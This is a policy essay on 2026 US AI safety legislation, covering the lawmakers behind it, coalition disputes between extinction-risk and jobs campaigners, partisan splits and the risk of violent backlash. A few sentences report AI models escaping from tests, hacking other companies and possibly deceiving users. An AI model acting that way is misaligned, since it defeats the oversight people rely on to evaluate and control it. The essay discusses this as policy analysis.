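The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that requiring approval before release restrains companies only as far as the agency in charge has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. That agency would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Because there are only about five frontier developers to assess, the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry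 of private assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act's approach over the other two, provided Congress funds it.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that could directly slow development. CAISI could limit the growth of a model's capabilities or of the resources used to build it, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, which a law protecting accountants' jobs would not restrict. The limits would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so an international slowdown would still need a treaty or something like it.

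Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not have to follow most of its rules until July 2028, though the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

### What moved lawmakers

The bills' sponsors cite the incidents as a reason to legislate. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models escape from tests and hack other companies.

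But the change in Washington began earlier. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates it to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump administration officials had dismissed talk of security risks for months, but then changed what they said and did. By early July, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the government was in effect already approving a release. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and opened it to everyone only after the administration agreed. Officials therefore seem to have been responding to models' capabilities well before the summer's incidents became public.

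The public played a small part in this. About two dozen people attended the September rally in San Francisco, yet within three months senators and representatives had written the most detailed AI safety bills so far. Fear of losing control of AI can evidently shape legislation through officials, experts and news coverage without a mass movement.

Passing a law is harder than writing one. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump still opposed regulation then. He could veto any of the three bills, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A movement that brought voters to Republican offices might matter much more in getting a bill passed than it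 did while experts were drafting the text.

Public fear could also produce a weak law that only appears to address the problem. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make it even harder to stop a dangerous release, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules. The Great American AI Act posed a similar risk because it would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Bullock thought it was the best federal safety framework proposed by July, but still harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. The three December bills all let states pass stricter rules, which is a large change in six months.

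### One movement or two

Safety advocates disagree about whether to join forces with people who are angry about data centres or about AI's effects on jobs and children. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the dispute in spring 2026. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that organized groups will shape the result. He thinks concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres can bring hundreds of people to a protest, but doubts that talk of extinction can. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination".

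The safety movement seems to be missing many of the people who dislike AI most. A rally in San Francisco in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them men. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) cites an NBC poll from the same month in which unfavourable views of AI led favourable ones by 41 points among women under 50. Among men over 50, favourable views were slightly ahead.

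Some researchers go further and treat job protection as part of AI safety. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that people who no longer do a society's work may lose influence over that society as well as their income. Grace describes a similar, gradual route to human powerlessness. If they are right, laws that keep people in work would reduce one kind of loss of control, but such laws wouldn't stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test environment.

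Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement around AI. He worries that a campaign about everyone's grievances would end up dropping extinction risk as an issue, because popular demands, such as stopping data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He thinks safety advocates' main assets are their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both.

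The history of the Great American AI Act is slight evidence against Leicht's main worry. The June draft combined frontier safety with rules on the workforce and education, and industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's contents, but no disclosure of layoffs. The sponsors therefore kept safety rules when they narrowed their proposal, and apparently dropped the provisions on jobs. However, no mass movement was bargaining over that bill. If a bill depended on unions for votes, its safety rules might be easier to give up than its jobs provisions.

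The data centre campaigns support Leicht better, because so few of their demands were about keeping AI under control.

AI companies might also settle with a broad movement by paying it. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and Anthropic has floated a programme to help displaced workers adjust. The West Coast dockworkers accepted a similar bargain in 1960. Hall thinks the companies' offers will fail, partly because the public won't trust a settlement designed by the firms that caused the problem, and partly because voters will want far more. But people who reject a small payment may still accept a large one. A union could honestly call such a deal a victory for its members, even though frontier development had not changed.

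A coalition could guard against this by agreeing in advance on a demand it will not trade away, such as outside testing before a company uses a model internally. That would answer part of Leicht's objection and be more precise than "slow down", but the coalition might lose some members over it. A nurses' union that had won staffing guarantees, for example, would have to keep fighting, perhaps at some expense, for tests that most of its members had never heard of.

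### How each fear divides the parties

Polls don't show clearly which fear is more partisan. In the Reuters poll, Democrats and Republicans differed by 14 points on job loss. In the Politico poll, Harris and Trump voters differed by 10 points on the risk to humanity and 14 points on a pause.

People may disagree more about policies than about fears. Hall finds broad agreement across parties when pollsters ask about regulating AI in general, but on more specific economic questions, Democrats want much more intervention than Republicans. State legislators differ in the same way. Democratic bills mostly restrict surveillance and automated decisions about workers, while Republican ones tend to collect data, encourage employers to report effects on jobs and plan for the workforce. Layoff reporting may therefore be the easiest jobs measure to pass with Republican votes, but it would do almost nothing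 to slow frontier development.

Several Republicans, including Moran, Obernolte and Maloy, have backed bills about control. Republican Senator Josh Hawley joined Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September to press for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

That support has shrunk as the proposals have become stronger. July's FRONTIER Act had a Republican sponsor, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. The MONITOR Act has no Republican backer and the SAFE AI Act has one. Specific rules may divide the parties on control too. Another explanation is the midterms, since Democrats who were about to run both chambers had less need to compromise.

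*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* argues that whether politicians can use AI for partisan gain depends on whom the public sees as its winners and losers. This suggests job loss is the easier fear for a party to exploit, because it has obvious losers and some very rich winners. Extinction has no winners, but slowing AI development to prevent it would create losers, including the electricians who build data centres, and a party could campaign on their behalf.

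### The dangers of a backlash

Two attacks took place within four days of each other in April 2026. Someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Then a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. He had written online that the race to build AI would probably end in human extinction.

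Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, uses these cases to argue that each kind of fear about AI can lead to violence in its own way. Someone angry about lost work or a local data centre is reacting to harm he thinks has already happened or will soon reach his town. Someone who fears extinction wants to prevent it, so he may choose targets whose loss would delay AI. Either person must believe that lawful methods have failed before he turns to violence.

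Veilleux-Lepage expects that as executives hire more guards, attackers will turn to less protected people, such as researchers on open campuses and local officials. Animal rights extremists drove some scientists out of their field with threats and bombs. The same could happen to AI safety researchers, since they often work in the same buildings as people who make AI more powerful.

Violence is still extremely rare. Veilleux-Lepage counts fewer than a handful of alleged attackers among hundreds of millions of people with similar worries, and he doesn't claim to predict how many more there will be. But Transformer found some disturbing reactions on Reddit and Instagram, where people joked about the attack on Altman or offered to help with bail. These comments come only from people who chose to post, so they can't show how common that attitude is.

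What campaigners say can make violence more likely. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words. But Transformer points out that decades of climate activism, much of it about the survival of civilization, have produced less violence than one might expect. A movement may give angry people a peaceful way to act.

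Governments can also raise the risk of violence by treating opposition to AI as extremism, which Veilleux-Lepage warns will convince more people that lawful protest is useless. He cites research on anti-nuclear movements which found that governments avoided the worst escalation when they negotiated with opponents early. He recommends making somebody answerable for what AI does, through human oversight, enforceable audits and ways for people to seek redress. Fear of losing control of AI also leads to demands for audits and oversight, so a good safety law might reduce the risk of violence as well.

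A backlash over jobs could also strengthen authoritarian politicians. Kurer and researchers cited by Veilleux-Lepage link support for the radical right more to a sense of lost status than to material circumstances. The political scientist Jason Anastasopoulos suggests in the European Center for Populism Studies' *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos* that AI could spread populism to highly skilled workers, whom earlier machines mostly did not replace. Jacobs's survey found no clear shift to the right among workers who expected AI to replace them, but most of these workers still had their jobs.

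An authoritarian government might restrict AI in offices to please voters while building more powerful systems for its police and army. The public would see fewer chatbots and assume the danger had passed. The risk of catastrophe could rise because outside evaluators and journalists would find it much harder to learn what the government was building.

People who come to hate AI may not distinguish safety researchers from the rest of the industry. Many founders of the leading companies began by worrying about AI's dangers, which Daniel Filan of METR compared to people very concerned about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies. Miller expected a backlash to drive researchers out of the whole field, which would slow work on controlling AI as well as work on making it stronger. A blanket cut in computing power would have a similar effect, because researchers need access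 to a large model and enough computers to run it many times to find out whether it is deceiving its users.
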